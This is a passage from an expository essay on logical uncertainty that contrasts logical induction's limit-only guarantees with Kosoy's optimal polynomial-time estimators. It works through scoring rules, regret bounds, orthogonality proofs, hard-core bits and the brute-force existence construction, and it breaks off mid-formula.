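# Learning-theoretic critiques of logical induction and alternatives with explicit error bounds

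## Uncertainty about computations and the kinds of guarantee on offer

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one knows but that one has not computed, such as the output of a known program. Researchers study how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to such facts, and what they can prove about the quality of those probabilities.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduces the subject with a licence plate. Two friends see a car with the number 7614829. One claims that the number is composite and offers the other odds of 10 to 1 against its being prime. Neither can factor a seven-digit number in their head, but some facts are within reach. By the prime number theorem, about one integer in every ln n is prime in the neighbourhood of n, and ln 7614829 is about 15.8, so the starting probability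 is 0.063. The number is odd. Half of all integers are odd, and they include every prime above 2, so the probability doubles. The number is not divisible by 3, which is true of two thirds of integers and contributes a factor of 3/2, and it is not divisible by 5, which contributes 5/4:

0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy rounds the first factor to 0.06 and arrives at 22%. At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the probability exceeds one in eleven, so the second friend accepts. He loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

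More arithmetic would have changed the estimate without another look at the car. Each further prime that fails to divide the number raises the probability that it is prime. Trial division by every prime below 271 would have raised that probability to a little over 60%, and dividing by 271 would then have reduced it to zero, because 271 is a factor.

Ordinary probability theory cannot account for the 24%. Kosoy points out that the question is meaningless on the frequentist reading, because this number is either prime or not and there is no frequency to observe. On the classical Bayesian reading, a probability expresses missing information, and here no information is missing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difficulty with a short argument. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is also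 true. The laws of probability require that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability zero. A reasoner who fully obeys these laws must therefore already know every digit of π. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and several later writers proposed applying the inequality only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This does not determine which probabilities to assign before the proof.

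### Scoring a probability when the answer is fixed

If the axioms do not pick out a good probability for φ, one can judge the reasoner by results over many questions. The Brier score of a forecast p on a yes-or-no question is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. The forecast of 0.24 for the licence plate costs about 0.06, while a flat "composite" costs nothing, so on a single question a bold guess can win. Over many questions the advantage disappears. If a fraction q of them have the answer yes, a forecaster who says p every time pays on average

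q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For questions with several possible answers, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, add up the squared errors over all of them: a forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 costs 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 when the first outcome occurs.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability p, about a fraction p occur. Calibration alone is a weak standard. For example, suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that each integer near 7.6 million is prime. The first assigns 6.3% to every integer. The second tests for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and assigns zero if any of them divides the integer and 24% otherwise. Both are calibrated, but the average Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.059 for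 the first and 0.048 for the second. The second does better because it does a little more computation, so a sensible standard has to compare a reasoner with others that have similar resources.

Those resources are usually limited to polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. Trial division does not, because it may need on the order of 10^(n/2) divisions for a number of n digits, which is infeasible at a hundred digits. Kosoy's proposal, the optimal polynomial-time estimator, is roughly a polynomial-time algorithm whose average squared error no other polynomial-time algorithm can noticeably beat.

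Scoring a forecast also requires an answer to compare it with. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled within a time known in advance. Kosoy contrasts it with the claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its proper divisors), which may take an unknown length of time to resolve or never be resolved, and with the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Kosoy doubts that such sentences have meaningful probabilities and instead works with families of questions drawn at random from a known distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues, by contrast, assign probabilities to every sentence of a formal language.

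### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose a learner makes forecasts in rounds and sees the right answer after each one. The weakest useful guarantee is convergence in the limit, meaning that the error tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner could still behave in any way during the first trillion rounds.

A rate of convergence also bounds how fast the error shrinks. For example, the error after n rounds might be at most C/√n, or C times some other function of n. If C is 1, the error is at most 0.01 from round 10,000 on. If C is unknown, we still know how the bound shrinks as n grows, but we can't calculate how many rounds it takes to reach a given error.

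A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner ever makes, but not when it makes them. If one of N hypotheses answers every question correctly, a learner can follow the majority of the hypotheses not yet refuted. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 20 for about a million hypotheses. But if the last two remaining hypotheses first disagree in round one billion, the final mistake may come then. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) extends such bounds to infinite lists of hypotheses. Its learner follows whichever hypothesis has the smallest sum of its position in the list and its errors so far. If the true hypothesis is number k, the learner makes at most k² mistakes.

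Both arguments rest on realizability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would take far more computation than the agent can perform. The assumption also fails for logical uncertainty if the hypotheses are fast programs and no fast program computes the answers.

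A regret bound can hold without the realizability assumption. Regret is the gap between the learner's total loss (or reward) and that of a benchmark, such as the best hypothesis in hindsight, and a regret bound limits this gap after T rounds, for every T. If the regret is at most √T, then after 10,000 rounds the learner has made at most 100 more errors than the benchmark, or 0.01 per round, and this average bound keeps shrinking as T grows. The learner may still do badly if every hypothesis does. For yes-or-no answers marked right or wrong, Lu shows that without realizability, no learner can in general achieve regret that grows more slowly than order √T.

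Any of the four guarantees can be uniform or pointwise. A uniform guarantee gives one bound for every environment in a class, while a pointwise guarantee lets the bound depend on the environment. The limit of log₂ N mistakes is uniform, and Lu's k² bound is pointwise because k can be arbitrarily large. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) describes the difference as the order of quantifiers, meaning whether one chooses the constants before or after the environment.

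The gap between the two can be wide. For example, if the error in environment k after n rounds is (1/k)·e^(−n/k), it falls exponentially in every environment. But at any given n, the error is largest in environment k = n, where it is 1/(e·n), so the best uniform rate is only 1/n. Without the factor 1/k, the error still falls exponentially in each environment, but at every n some environment has an error close to 1, so there is no uniform guarantee. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues found both patterns in real learning problems in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020). In worse cases, which Hanneke and Moran call "arbitrarily slow", some learner converges in every environment, but for any learner and any rate, there is an environment in which that learner is slower than that rate.

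Guarantees also differ in whether they average over environments. Under a Bayesian guarantee, the learner does well on average over a prior, which is an initial assignment of probabilities to environments. Under a frequentist guarantee, it does well in every environment in the class. The two agree in the limit for a countable list of environments that each have positive prior probability. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets out a theorem that, in this case, the average regret tends to zero exactly when the regret in each environment does. At finite times the two guarantees can differ, because an average regret of 0.001 permits a regret of 1,000 in an environment whose prior probability is one in a million. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy objects to averages because we only ever observe one universe, and doing well across an ensemble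 doesn't ensure doing well in that one.

### A bound worked out: prediction with expert advice

One classical result illustrates what an explicit bound looks like. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) describes the setting. In every round, each of N experts announces a probability for each possible next symbol. The learner sees these forecasts and announces its own. The symbol then appears, and the learner suffers the log loss −ln m, where m is the probability it gave that symbol. The symbols may come from any source, including an adversary.

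A learner that applies Bayes' rule starts with weight 1/N on each expert and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each symbol, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the symbol, then divides all the weights by their sum. That sum is m, the probability the learner itself gave the symbol in that round.

Write Pᵢ for the product, over all T rounds, of the probabilities that expert i gave to the symbols that appeared, and M for the same product for the learner. Each round's m appears once as a factor of M and once as the divisor in the next round's weights, so the two cancel, which leaves

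M = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

No term in this sum is negative, so M is at least Pᵢ/N for every expert i. The total log loss is minus the logarithm of the product. Taking logarithms and reversing signs gives

learner's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss + ln N

If one expert always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.9 and a second always gives it 0.5, they assign the sequence 1, 1, 1 probabilities of 0.729 and 0.125. The learner assigns it their average, 0.427. Its regret against the better expert is ln(0.729/0.427), about 0.53, which is below the two-expert bound of ln 2, about 0.69.

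For N = 2²⁰, slightly more than a million experts, ln N is about 13.9. The learner's total loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than this, whether T is a hundred or a billion. The guarantee for this Bayesian method is frequentist, since it holds for every sequence. It is also uniform over the experts and does not need realizability. If realizability holds, and one expert gives every true symbol probability 1, the learner's total loss is at most 13.9. Each round in which the learner gives the truth a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2 to that loss, so there are at most 20 such rounds, the same bound as for the learner that follows the majority.

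Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many experts. If expert i starts with weight wᵢ, the same derivation gives ln(1/wᵢ) in place of ln N. The bound is then pointwise, meaning that it depends on the expert, and an expert with a tiny weight may gain a large lead before the learner catches up.

The bound stays constant in T, whereas Lu's grows like √T, because the log loss rewards hedged forecasts, as does the Brier score. Vovk and Zhdanov prove the same ln N bound for the Brier score, using a different rule for combining forecasts, and show that no learner can guarantee a smaller constant. They tested their algorithm on 6,473 English football matches, with eight bookmakers as the experts. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm's total loss exceeds the best bookmaker's by at most ln 8, about 2.1, and in the test the two totals stayed close throughout.

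Doubling the number of experts adds only 0.69 to the bound but doubles the computation in every round. If the experts are all the programs of up to a given length, each extra bit of length doubles the computation. The ln N bound also holds only against single experts, and a fixed blend of experts may do much better than any one of them. For blends, Orseau and colleagues prove a bound of 2√(T·N·ln N) + ln N for an algorithm whose running time per round is proportional to N. With a million experts, that bound does not guarantee an average regret below 0.01 until about 550 billion rounds. Other methods have bounds that grow only logarithmically with T, but they take more computation per round.

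Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 theory of logical induction covers every mathematical sentence, but it guarantees good probabilities only in the limit, and they acknowledge its "poor convergence bounds". Critics object that this guarantee leaves open how good the probabilities are after any finite number of steps. Kosoy has defended the limit results as a necessary step towards stronger ones, but argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a theory of agents must also establish how fast they learn.

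## 2016: Optimal polynomial-time estimators and why they behave like probabilities

Kosoy's own theory of logical uncertainty dates from August 2016, a month before logical induction. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in the journal FLAP in 2020. The theory defines the best estimate that a polynomial-time algorithm can make, then proves that such estimates satisfy close analogues of the laws of probability.

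Most earlier writers assigned probabilities to the sentences of a formal logic. Kosoy did not, because it is unclear what would settle a bet on a sentence such as "no odd number is perfect." If the sentence is true, checking odd numbers one by one can never confirm it. A proof would settle the bet only for someone already certain that the axioms are consistent, and Kosoy suggests that we know they are only from experience.

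This choice narrows the scope, since a formal logic can express far more questions than Kosoy's examples cover. But according to Kosoy, the earlier constructions for logical sentences either needed enormous computations, and in some cases an oracle that decides which programs halt, or had properties that gave much weaker justification for calling their numbers probabilities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley partly funded the work on optimal estimators and announced it in December 2016. MIRI's *New paper* describes an optimal estimator as giving probabilities to an entire family of questions at once. The theory doesn't assign a probability to one question by itself. An algorithm can simply store the correct answers to any finite list of questions, so it takes infinitely many questions to distinguish a good method from a lucky one.

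### Defining the best feasible estimate

Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is even. The estimate with the least expected squared error is 4 for an even result (the average of 2, 4 and 6) and 3 for an odd one (the average of 1, 3 and 5). So we can define the conditional expectation as the function with the least expected squared error among those that use only the parity. Kosoy keeps this definition but changes the set of allowed functions, which may use everything in the question but must run in polynomial time.

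A distributional estimation problem is a pair (D, f). D is a sequence of probability distributions Dₖ over strings of bits that encode questions, where k typically measures the size of the questions. The function f gives the true answer to each question, which can be any number within fixed limits. If the only answers are 0 and 1, estimates of f serve as probabilities.

For example, Dₖ could pick two random primes of k digits and multiply them, and f could be 1 if both primes end in the same digit and 0 otherwise. The product determines the answer, but nobody knows how to factor such products in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. The last digit of the product still helps. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about equally often. If the product ends in 3 or 7, the two primes must have different last digits, so the answer is 0. If it ends in 1, the primes end in 1 and 1, 9 and 9, 3 and 7,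 or 7 and 3, so the probability that the answer is 1 is 1/2. The same is true if it ends in 9. This estimate has an average squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for always estimating 1/4. Primality would be a less useful example, because mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for it since 2002, so the best feasible estimate is the right answer.

An algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for (D, f) if it runs in polynomial time and, for every polynomial-time competitor Q and every k,

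E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions from Dₖ and any coin flips the algorithms make. The error term ε must belong to a class chosen in advance. One choice is the negligible functions, which fall faster than 1/kⁿ for every positive n. Another is all functions below some constant multiple of 1/k. The class must contain the sum of any two of its members, so that errors remain acceptable when a proof adds them up.

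The term ε may differ between competitors. With the class for 1/k, for example, P's average error exceeds Q's by at most M/k, where M depends on Q and may be huge. The guarantee is therefore a rate of convergence for each competitor separately.

Kosoy took the pairs (D, f) from average-case complexity theory, the study of problems that are hard on typical inputs. In that theory, an algorithm must give the exact answer on all but a small share of the questions, which amounts to requiring a small E[(P − f)²]. But an optimal estimator may have a large error for every k, as long as no efficient algorithm has a noticeably smaller one.

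An algorithm can be optimal even if nobody can justify its estimates. Suppose the questions are random even numbers above 2, and f is 1 if the number is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that always outputs 1 makes no errors and is optimal, whether or not anyone has a proof. An estimate of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the answer is 1, because an algorithm can be optimal under squared error and still be certain of the wrong answer on a vanishing share of questions. Under log loss, a single such mistake would make the loss infinite. Kosoy considered a logarithmic score but set it aside because it creates other difficulties.

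### Random bits and advice

The definition also limits how many random bits the algorithms use and how much advice they receive. Advice is a string that the algorithm is given rather than having to compute, and it depends only on size parameters such as k. The algorithm receives the same string for every question from D₁₀₀, so the advice can contain constants that took years to compute, but it can't be tailored to a particular question. Kosoy interprets advice as precomputation, slow work done once so that the algorithm can then answer each question quickly. The definition also permits advice that no program can compute, which this interpretation doesn't cover. MIRI describes algorithms with advice as roughly programs with infinitely long source code.

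The advice has zero, constant, logarithmic or polynomial length, depending on the theorem. Even 20 bits can select one of about a million programs, and a different one for each k. Allowing more advice admits more candidates for P but also more competitors that P has to match, so it doesn't necessarily make optimality easier or harder to achieve.

An optimal estimator stays optimal even if its competitors get extra coin flips, up to the number of bits of advice allowed. This is because some particular sequence of flips does at least as well as the average, and the advice can store that sequence.

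Kosoy allows advice partly because, with enough of it, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator for a suitable class of errors. Several of the theorems that follow also depend on advice.

### Errors that no efficient test can predict

Suppose that P gives an estimate of 1/2 to every product of primes ending in 1 or 9, but that among those whose first digit is also 1, the primes' last digits match 60% of the time. P would then not be optimal, because a competitor could raise the estimate for that group and reduce its error. In general, no efficient method can predict the direction of an optimal estimator's errors. To make this precise, let a test S be a polynomial-time algorithm that sees the question and P's estimate and outputs a number within fixed limits. Kosoy's orthogonality condition is that, for every test S,

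|E[(P − f)·S]| ≤ ε(k)

where ε again belongs to the chosen class and may depend on S. Kosoy describes this as a game against an adversary who looks at each estimate and predicts whether it is too high or too low. The name comes from geometry. If p is the point of a plane nearest to a point f outside it, the line from p to f is perpendicular to the plane. Here the efficient algorithms play the part of the plane, and an average of zero for (P − f)·S corresponds to a right angle.

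To derive the condition from optimality, take a test S with values between −1 and 1 and consider the competitor Q = P − tS for a small number t. Optimality gives

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(P − tS − f)²] + ε

and expanding the square on the right gives

E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2t·E[(P − f)·S] + t²·E[S²]

The term E[(P − f)²] cancels, and E[S²] is at most 1, so

2t·E[(P − f)·S] ≤ t² + ε

Now choose t to have the same sign as E[(P − f)·S] and divide by 2|t|:

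|E[(P − f)·S]| ≤ |t|/2 + ε/(2|t|)

The right-hand side has a minimum of √ε, at |t| = √ε, so an estimator within 0.0001 of optimal can have a correlation of up to 0.01 with a test.

The proof uses advice to give the competitor the value of t, which changes with k. Kosoy restricts |t| to powers of two, which raises the bound by at most a quarter, so the advice only has to contain the sign and the exponent. This takes very few bits. Even if ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the exponent is 500, which fits in nine bits. All the competitors P − tS are the same program with different advice, so picking the one with the least error at each k gives a single competitor whose ε works for the whole family. This avoids an apparent circularity in the proof, where t depends on ε, but ε comes from the optimality inequality for Q, which depends on t.

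The square root is unavoidable, as a fair coin shows. An estimator that always outputs 0.51 has an average squared error of 0.2501, only 0.0001 above the best possible. That excess is the square of the estimator's distance from the true probability. The test that always outputs 1 measures the distance itself, so it detects the full bias of 0.01.

The converse costs no square root and needs no advice. Suppose P passes every test, and let Q be any efficient competitor. Writing Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f) and expanding the square gives, after rearrangement,

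E[(P − f)²] = E[(Q − f)²] − E[(Q − P)²] + 2·E[(P − f)·(P − Q)]

The difference P − Q is an admissible test, since an efficient algorithm given P's estimate can compute Q and subtract. The last term is therefore at most 2ε. The middle term is never positive, so dropping it leaves the optimality inequality with an error of 2ε. Orthogonality is thus the slightly stronger property, and most of Kosoy's later proofs start from it. Complexity theorists use related conditions; *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), for example, also requires a predictor's errors to be nearly uncorrelated with functions of its own outputs.

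### A fixed bit that is as good as a coin flip

Proving an estimator optimal requires proving that no efficient algorithm can do better, which is usually infeasible. Kosoy's worked example avoids this difficulty by assuming that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. A one-way function g is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given g(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding x. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

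Let g be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output. Choose two random strings x and y of k bits each. Given g(x) and y, the problem is to decide whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0). If x is 1011 and y is 1101, they share a 1 in the first and fourth positions, so the answer is 0. g(x) and y together determine the answer, because g(x) determines x. But a theorem of Goldreich and Levin implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guess the answer with a probability noticeably above 1/2. Cryptographers call such an answer a hard-core bit.

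Kosoy proves that the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for this bit. Its squared error is 1/4 on every question. Suppose an efficient competitor Q had an average squared error of 1/4 − δ. One could turn Q into a guesser that answers 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. If the bit is b, the guesser is wrong with probability |Q − b|. The average of a quantity is at most the square root of the average of its square, so

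probability of a wrong guess ≤ √(1/4 − δ) ≤ 1/2 − δ

A competitor with a squared error of 0.24, for instance, could be turned into a guesser that would be right at least 51% of the time. By the Goldreich-Levin theorem, δ must be negligible, so no efficient competitor beats the constant 1/2 by more than a negligible amount.

The error of this optimal estimator stays at 1/4 as k grows. If such functions exist, some problems that no efficient algorithm can solve, even on average, still have optimal estimators. The argument extends to competitors with polynomial advice if g is hard for them to invert too. Kosoy presents the result as the complement of pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic process whose output looks random to efficient algorithms, and an optimal estimator computes the averages of that apparent randomness. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*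 (2023) covers the more general case where no test in a class can distinguish a function from a constant v, which need not be 1/2.

### Which laws of probability carry over

Take all the questions on which P's estimate lies between a and b, and let α be their total probability under Dₖ. Kosoy proves that the average true answer to these questions lies between

a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α)

This is a form of calibration, and it follows from optimality. If P's estimates in the group were too high by β on average, a competitor that subtracted β from them would reduce the average squared error by β² within the group and by αβ² overall. Optimality limits this gain to ε, so β is at most √(ε/α). If ε is one in a million and the group contains a tenth of the questions, the estimates are calibrated to within about 0.003. For a group containing one in 10,000 questions the margin is 0.1, and for one in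 a million the theorem gives no useful bound. Since β varies with k, the competitor needs it as advice, which takes about 20 bits for an accuracy of one in a million.

The same argument covers any group that an efficient algorithm can pick out, whether or not P's estimates define it. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration. The forecaster who gives every integer near 7.6 million the same chance of being prime fails to meet it, because an efficient algorithm can pick out the integers that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A similar theorem shows that P remains optimal if a polynomial-time rule changes how much each question counts under D, although the permitted error grows as the rule concentrates on rarer questions. Both theorems assume that advice is available.

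Additivity follows almost at once from orthogonality. If P₁ and P₂ satisfy the condition for the functions f₁ and f₂, then for any test S,

E[(P₁ + P₂ − f₁ − f₂)·S] = E[(P₁ − f₁)·S] + E[(P₂ − f₂)·S]

and both terms on the right are small. The sum P₁ + P₂ is therefore an orthogonal estimator for f₁ + f₂. In the example with two primes, suppose the product ends in 1 and that the last digit is all an efficient algorithm can use. The estimate that both primes end in 1 is 1/4, as is the estimate that both end in 9, and they add up to the 1/2 for matching digits. Estimators known only to be optimal first have to pass through the derivation with the square root, so their sum comes with a larger error.

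For conditional probability, one could simply define the probability of A given L as the probability of both divided by the probability of L. Kosoy instead defines it independently, as the optimal estimate when the questions come from Dₖ restricted to those where L holds, and proves that the two agree. Let L(x) be 1 if L holds for question x and 0 otherwise. Let U be an orthogonal estimator for L, and V one for f on the restricted distribution. The error of their product splits into two parts:

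U·V − L·f = (U − L)·V + L·(V − f)

Multiplying by a test S and averaging turns the first part into the error of U against the test V·S, which is small. The second part becomes the probability of L times the error of V on questions where L holds. So U·V is an orthogonal estimator for L·f, even if the error of V is as large as ε divided by the probability of L.

Division also works, but if L holds for one question in a hundred, the bound on the error of the conditional estimate is a hundred times as large. The quotient also needs upper and lower limits, because the estimate for L may be close to zero. For a product ending in 1, the probability that both primes end in 1, given that their last digits match, is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2. One can calculate this without being able to tell whether the digits match, and the quotient has a value even for products where they don't. MIRI notes that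 one can condition on falsehoods in this way only while lacking the computing power to recognise them as false.

None of these laws has to hold exactly. For some products, the estimate that both primes end in 1 might be slightly higher than the estimate that their last digits match, although the first implies the second. Kosoy shows that one can cap the narrower event's estimate at the broader event's estimate without losing orthogonality. This does not bring back the difficulty with the digits of π, which comes from applying the laws of probability to a single sentence that happens to be true, because the laws here compare events across a whole family of questions.

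### Independence without chance

Kosoy calls the multiplication rule one of the paper's central results. Probabilities multiply when events are independent, but it is not obvious what independence means for facts that are already determined. Informally, Kosoy treats f₁ as independent of f₂ if learning f₂(x) tells an efficient algorithm nothing useful about f₁(x). The theorem covers one case where this is plausible, in which f₁(x) depends only on part of the question x, and anyone who sees that part can efficiently generate other questions that share it, along with their values of f₂. Learning f₂(x) then doesn't help, because one could have generated equivalent data without it. Under these conditions, the product of an orthogonal estimator for f₁ and one for f₂ is an orthogonal estimator for f₁·f₂.

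In the simplest case, the question consists of two questions chosen independently. It must be possible to generate examples of the first, and examples of the second with their answers. Kosoy compares this to an examiner who can set a problem knowing the solution, although neither the examiner nor the student could work it out from the problem alone.

Hard-core bits are of this kind, because whoever chooses x and y can compute both the question and the answer. Take two independent questions about hard-core bits, using a function that is hard to invert even with polynomial advice. The constant 1/2 is then optimal for each bit. It is also orthogonal, because the square root of a negligible error is still negligible. By the multiplication rule, the estimate that both bits are 1 is 1/4. The estimate that exactly one of them is 1 follows from additivity. For bits b₁ and b₂, the quantity b₁ + b₂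 − 2b₁b₂ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is

1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2

Kosoy sees the same kind of calculation in Yao's XOR lemma, a classical result about combining bits that are hard to predict. Complexity theorists had long known that computational hardness often behaves like missing information, but Kosoy thought nobody had formalised this systematically.

If both questions are the same, the rule would be wrong, since it would give 1/4 for the probability that a bit and its copy are both 1, and the correct value is 1/2. The theorem does not apply in this case because the shared part is the entire question, so generating another question that shares it, together with its answer, would mean computing the hard-core bit. Kosoy does not attempt a general definition of independence, so the multiplication rule has a narrower scope than the laws for sums and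 conditional probabilities.

### Carrying an estimator from one problem to another

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions, which translate the questions of one problem into questions of another with the same answers. An algorithm for the second problem then also solves the first. But an optimal estimator for the second problem does not always give an optimal estimator for the first, as Kosoy shows with hard-core bits. In an easy version of the problem, the question reveals both x and y, so an algorithm can simply count the shared positions. Replacing x by g(x) translates each easy question into a hard one with the same answer, and produces exactly the right distribution of hard questions. However, the translation hides information that an efficient algorithm could have used. The constant 1/2 is optimal for the hard questions, but it has a squared error of 1/4 on the easy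 ones, which can be answered with no error.

Kosoy therefore requires that a reduction be invertible in a weak sense. Given a translated question, one must be able to efficiently sample an original question that could have produced it, with approximately the right probabilities. With such a reduction, translating a question and then applying an optimal estimator for the second problem gives an optimal estimator for the first. For orthogonal estimators, this is a special case of the multiplication rule, with f₂ always equal to 1.

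These reductions are flexible enough that some classes of problems have a complete member, to which every other problem in the class reduces. One such class consists of NP problems whose questions an efficient algorithm can generate. A problem is in NP if its positive answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Kosoy adapts a standard construction to build a complete problem for this class. Each question in it contains a description of a problem, a program that generates questions, and a question the program produced. A suitable optimal estimator for this one problem would provide optimal estimators for the entire class.

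## 2016: When optimal estimators exist and how explicit their error bounds are

The definition of an optimal estimator doesn't ensure that one exists. Any algorithm that takes n³ steps on questions of size n might be noticeably less accurate than some algorithm that takes n⁴ steps, which might in turn be less accurate than one that takes n⁵. If this continued for every higher power of n, there would be no best polynomial-time algorithm.

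Kosoy avoids this by adding a second parameter, a time budget t. The size n still determines which questions come up, while t affects only how long the algorithms may run. Their running time must be polynomial in n and t. An optimal estimator then has to improve with t fast enough to keep up with every competitor. Theorem 5.1 shows that such an estimator exists for every problem, but it depends on advice that may be impossible to compute. Theorem 5.2 removes the need for this advice if one can efficiently generate questions together with their answers.

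### The best short program as advice

Let l be the base-2 logarithm of the budget, rounded down. In Theorem 5.1, the advice is a program of at most l bits with the lowest average squared error when run for t steps on questions of size n. The estimator runs this program on the question for t steps. For a budget of about a million steps, l is 20, and the advice is chosen from about two million programs.

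Choosing the program requires the right answers, and the theorem does not limit how hard these are to find. If the questions are about which programs halt, for instance, there may be no algorithm that produces the advice.

The theorem also works with longer advice, provided that its maximum length at least doubles when the budget is raised to some fixed power. Logarithmic length meets this condition because squaring t doubles log t. Polynomial length does too, but constant length does not. MIRI presents estimators with advice as theoretical tools for studying agents with limited computing power. Building a practical system would also require a method for constructing the estimator.

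### Finding the program by trial

Kosoy calls a problem samplable if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers. This is possible for hard-core bits. In the problem about the last digits of two primes, the algorithm picks the primes, notes whether their last digits match, and multiplies them.

The sampler's questions may follow a slightly different distribution from the true one, and its answers only have to be right on average. For example, suppose the answer is one bit of a secret string, and many strings lead to the same question. The true answer f is then the fraction of those strings in which the bit is 1, but the sampler may report the bit itself. This noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every program, so it doesn't change which program is best.

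With such a sampler, Kosoy's estimator finds a good program by brute force:

1. List every program of at most l bits.
2. Generate l⁴ random questions with their answers.
3. Run every program on every question for t steps and calculate its average squared error. An output that is not a number counts as 0, and an output outside the permitted range counts as the nearest permitted value.
4. Take the program with the lowest average error and run it on the question that needs an estimate.

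For l = 20, there are 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 programs and 20⁴ = 160,000 samples. With so many programs, one of them might do well on the samples by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits this risk. If squared errors lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a given program's average over N samples differs from its true average by more than m is at most

2·exp(−2Nm²)

For N = 160,000 and m = 0.008, this is about 2.6 in a billion. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the two million programs is off by that much is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, about 0.5%. So with more than 99% confidence, all the measured errors are within 0.008 of the true ones. In that case, the chosen program's true error may be up to 0.008 above its measured error, and the best program's up to 0.008 below, so the chosen program's true squared error is at most 0.016 higher than the best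 program's.

The search takes 2,097,151 × 160,000 program runs, or about 336 billion. At up to a million steps each, that is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 11 years at a billion steps per second. The search does not depend on the question being estimated, so one could run it once for each size and budget and reuse the chosen program.

The total is still polynomial in t. The programs have at most log t bits, so there are about 2t of them, and the search takes about 2t²(log t)⁴ steps. Each extra bit doubles both the number of programs and the budget, which makes the search nearly five times as long. A revised version of the proof uses 2l² samples when the answers lie between 0 and 1. For l = 20 that is only 800 samples and 1.7 billion runs, but the margin grows from 0.008 to 0.11. The chosen program could then be 0.22 worse than the best one, which is a weak guarantee because always answering 1/2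 has an error of 0.25.

Kosoy connects the theorem to agnostic learning, in which a learner competes with the best hypothesis in a class (here, a class of programs) without assuming realizability. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, an online post from March 2016, contains an early version of the theorem and compares the construction to Levin's universal search. Levin's method runs all programs in parallel until one outputs a solution that passes a check. Kosoy's estimator can't check an answer to a new question, so it tests the programs on questions whose answers it already has.

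The estimator needs only as much advice as the sampler. If the sampler needs none, the estimator is an ordinary program that someone could write today, yet it is optimal even against competing estimators that receive advice of logarithmic length.

### Which errors the theorems permit

The search covers only programs of up to l bits that run for t steps. A polynomial-time competitor may have longer code or take t² steps. The estimator may then do worse than the competitor at budget t, although it would catch up with a larger budget. Both existence proofs must show that this delay matters at relatively few budgets.

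A simplified version of the argument keeps n fixed and ignores sampling error. Let A(t) be the average squared error of the estimator with budget t, and B(t) that of the competitor. Suppose that with budget t², the search always includes whatever the competitor and the estimator itself did with budget t. Then A(t²) is at most B(t) and at most A(t), and

A(t) − B(t) ≤ A(t) − A(t²)

When the right-hand side is summed over the budgets t, t², t⁴, t⁸ and so on, each term cancels part of the next, so the total is at most A(t), the error at the first budget. If the search includes the program that always answers 1/2, A(t) is at most 1/4. No term is negative, so at most 25 of them can be 0.01 or more. The competitor's error can therefore be lower than the estimator's by 0.01 or more at no more than 25 of these budgets. Like a mistake bound, this limits the number of such budgets but doesn't identify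 which ones they are.

Kosoy builds the class of allowed errors around this argument. An error ε(n, t) belongs to the class if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every n,

Σ ε(n, t)/(t·log t) ≤ M·log log p(n)

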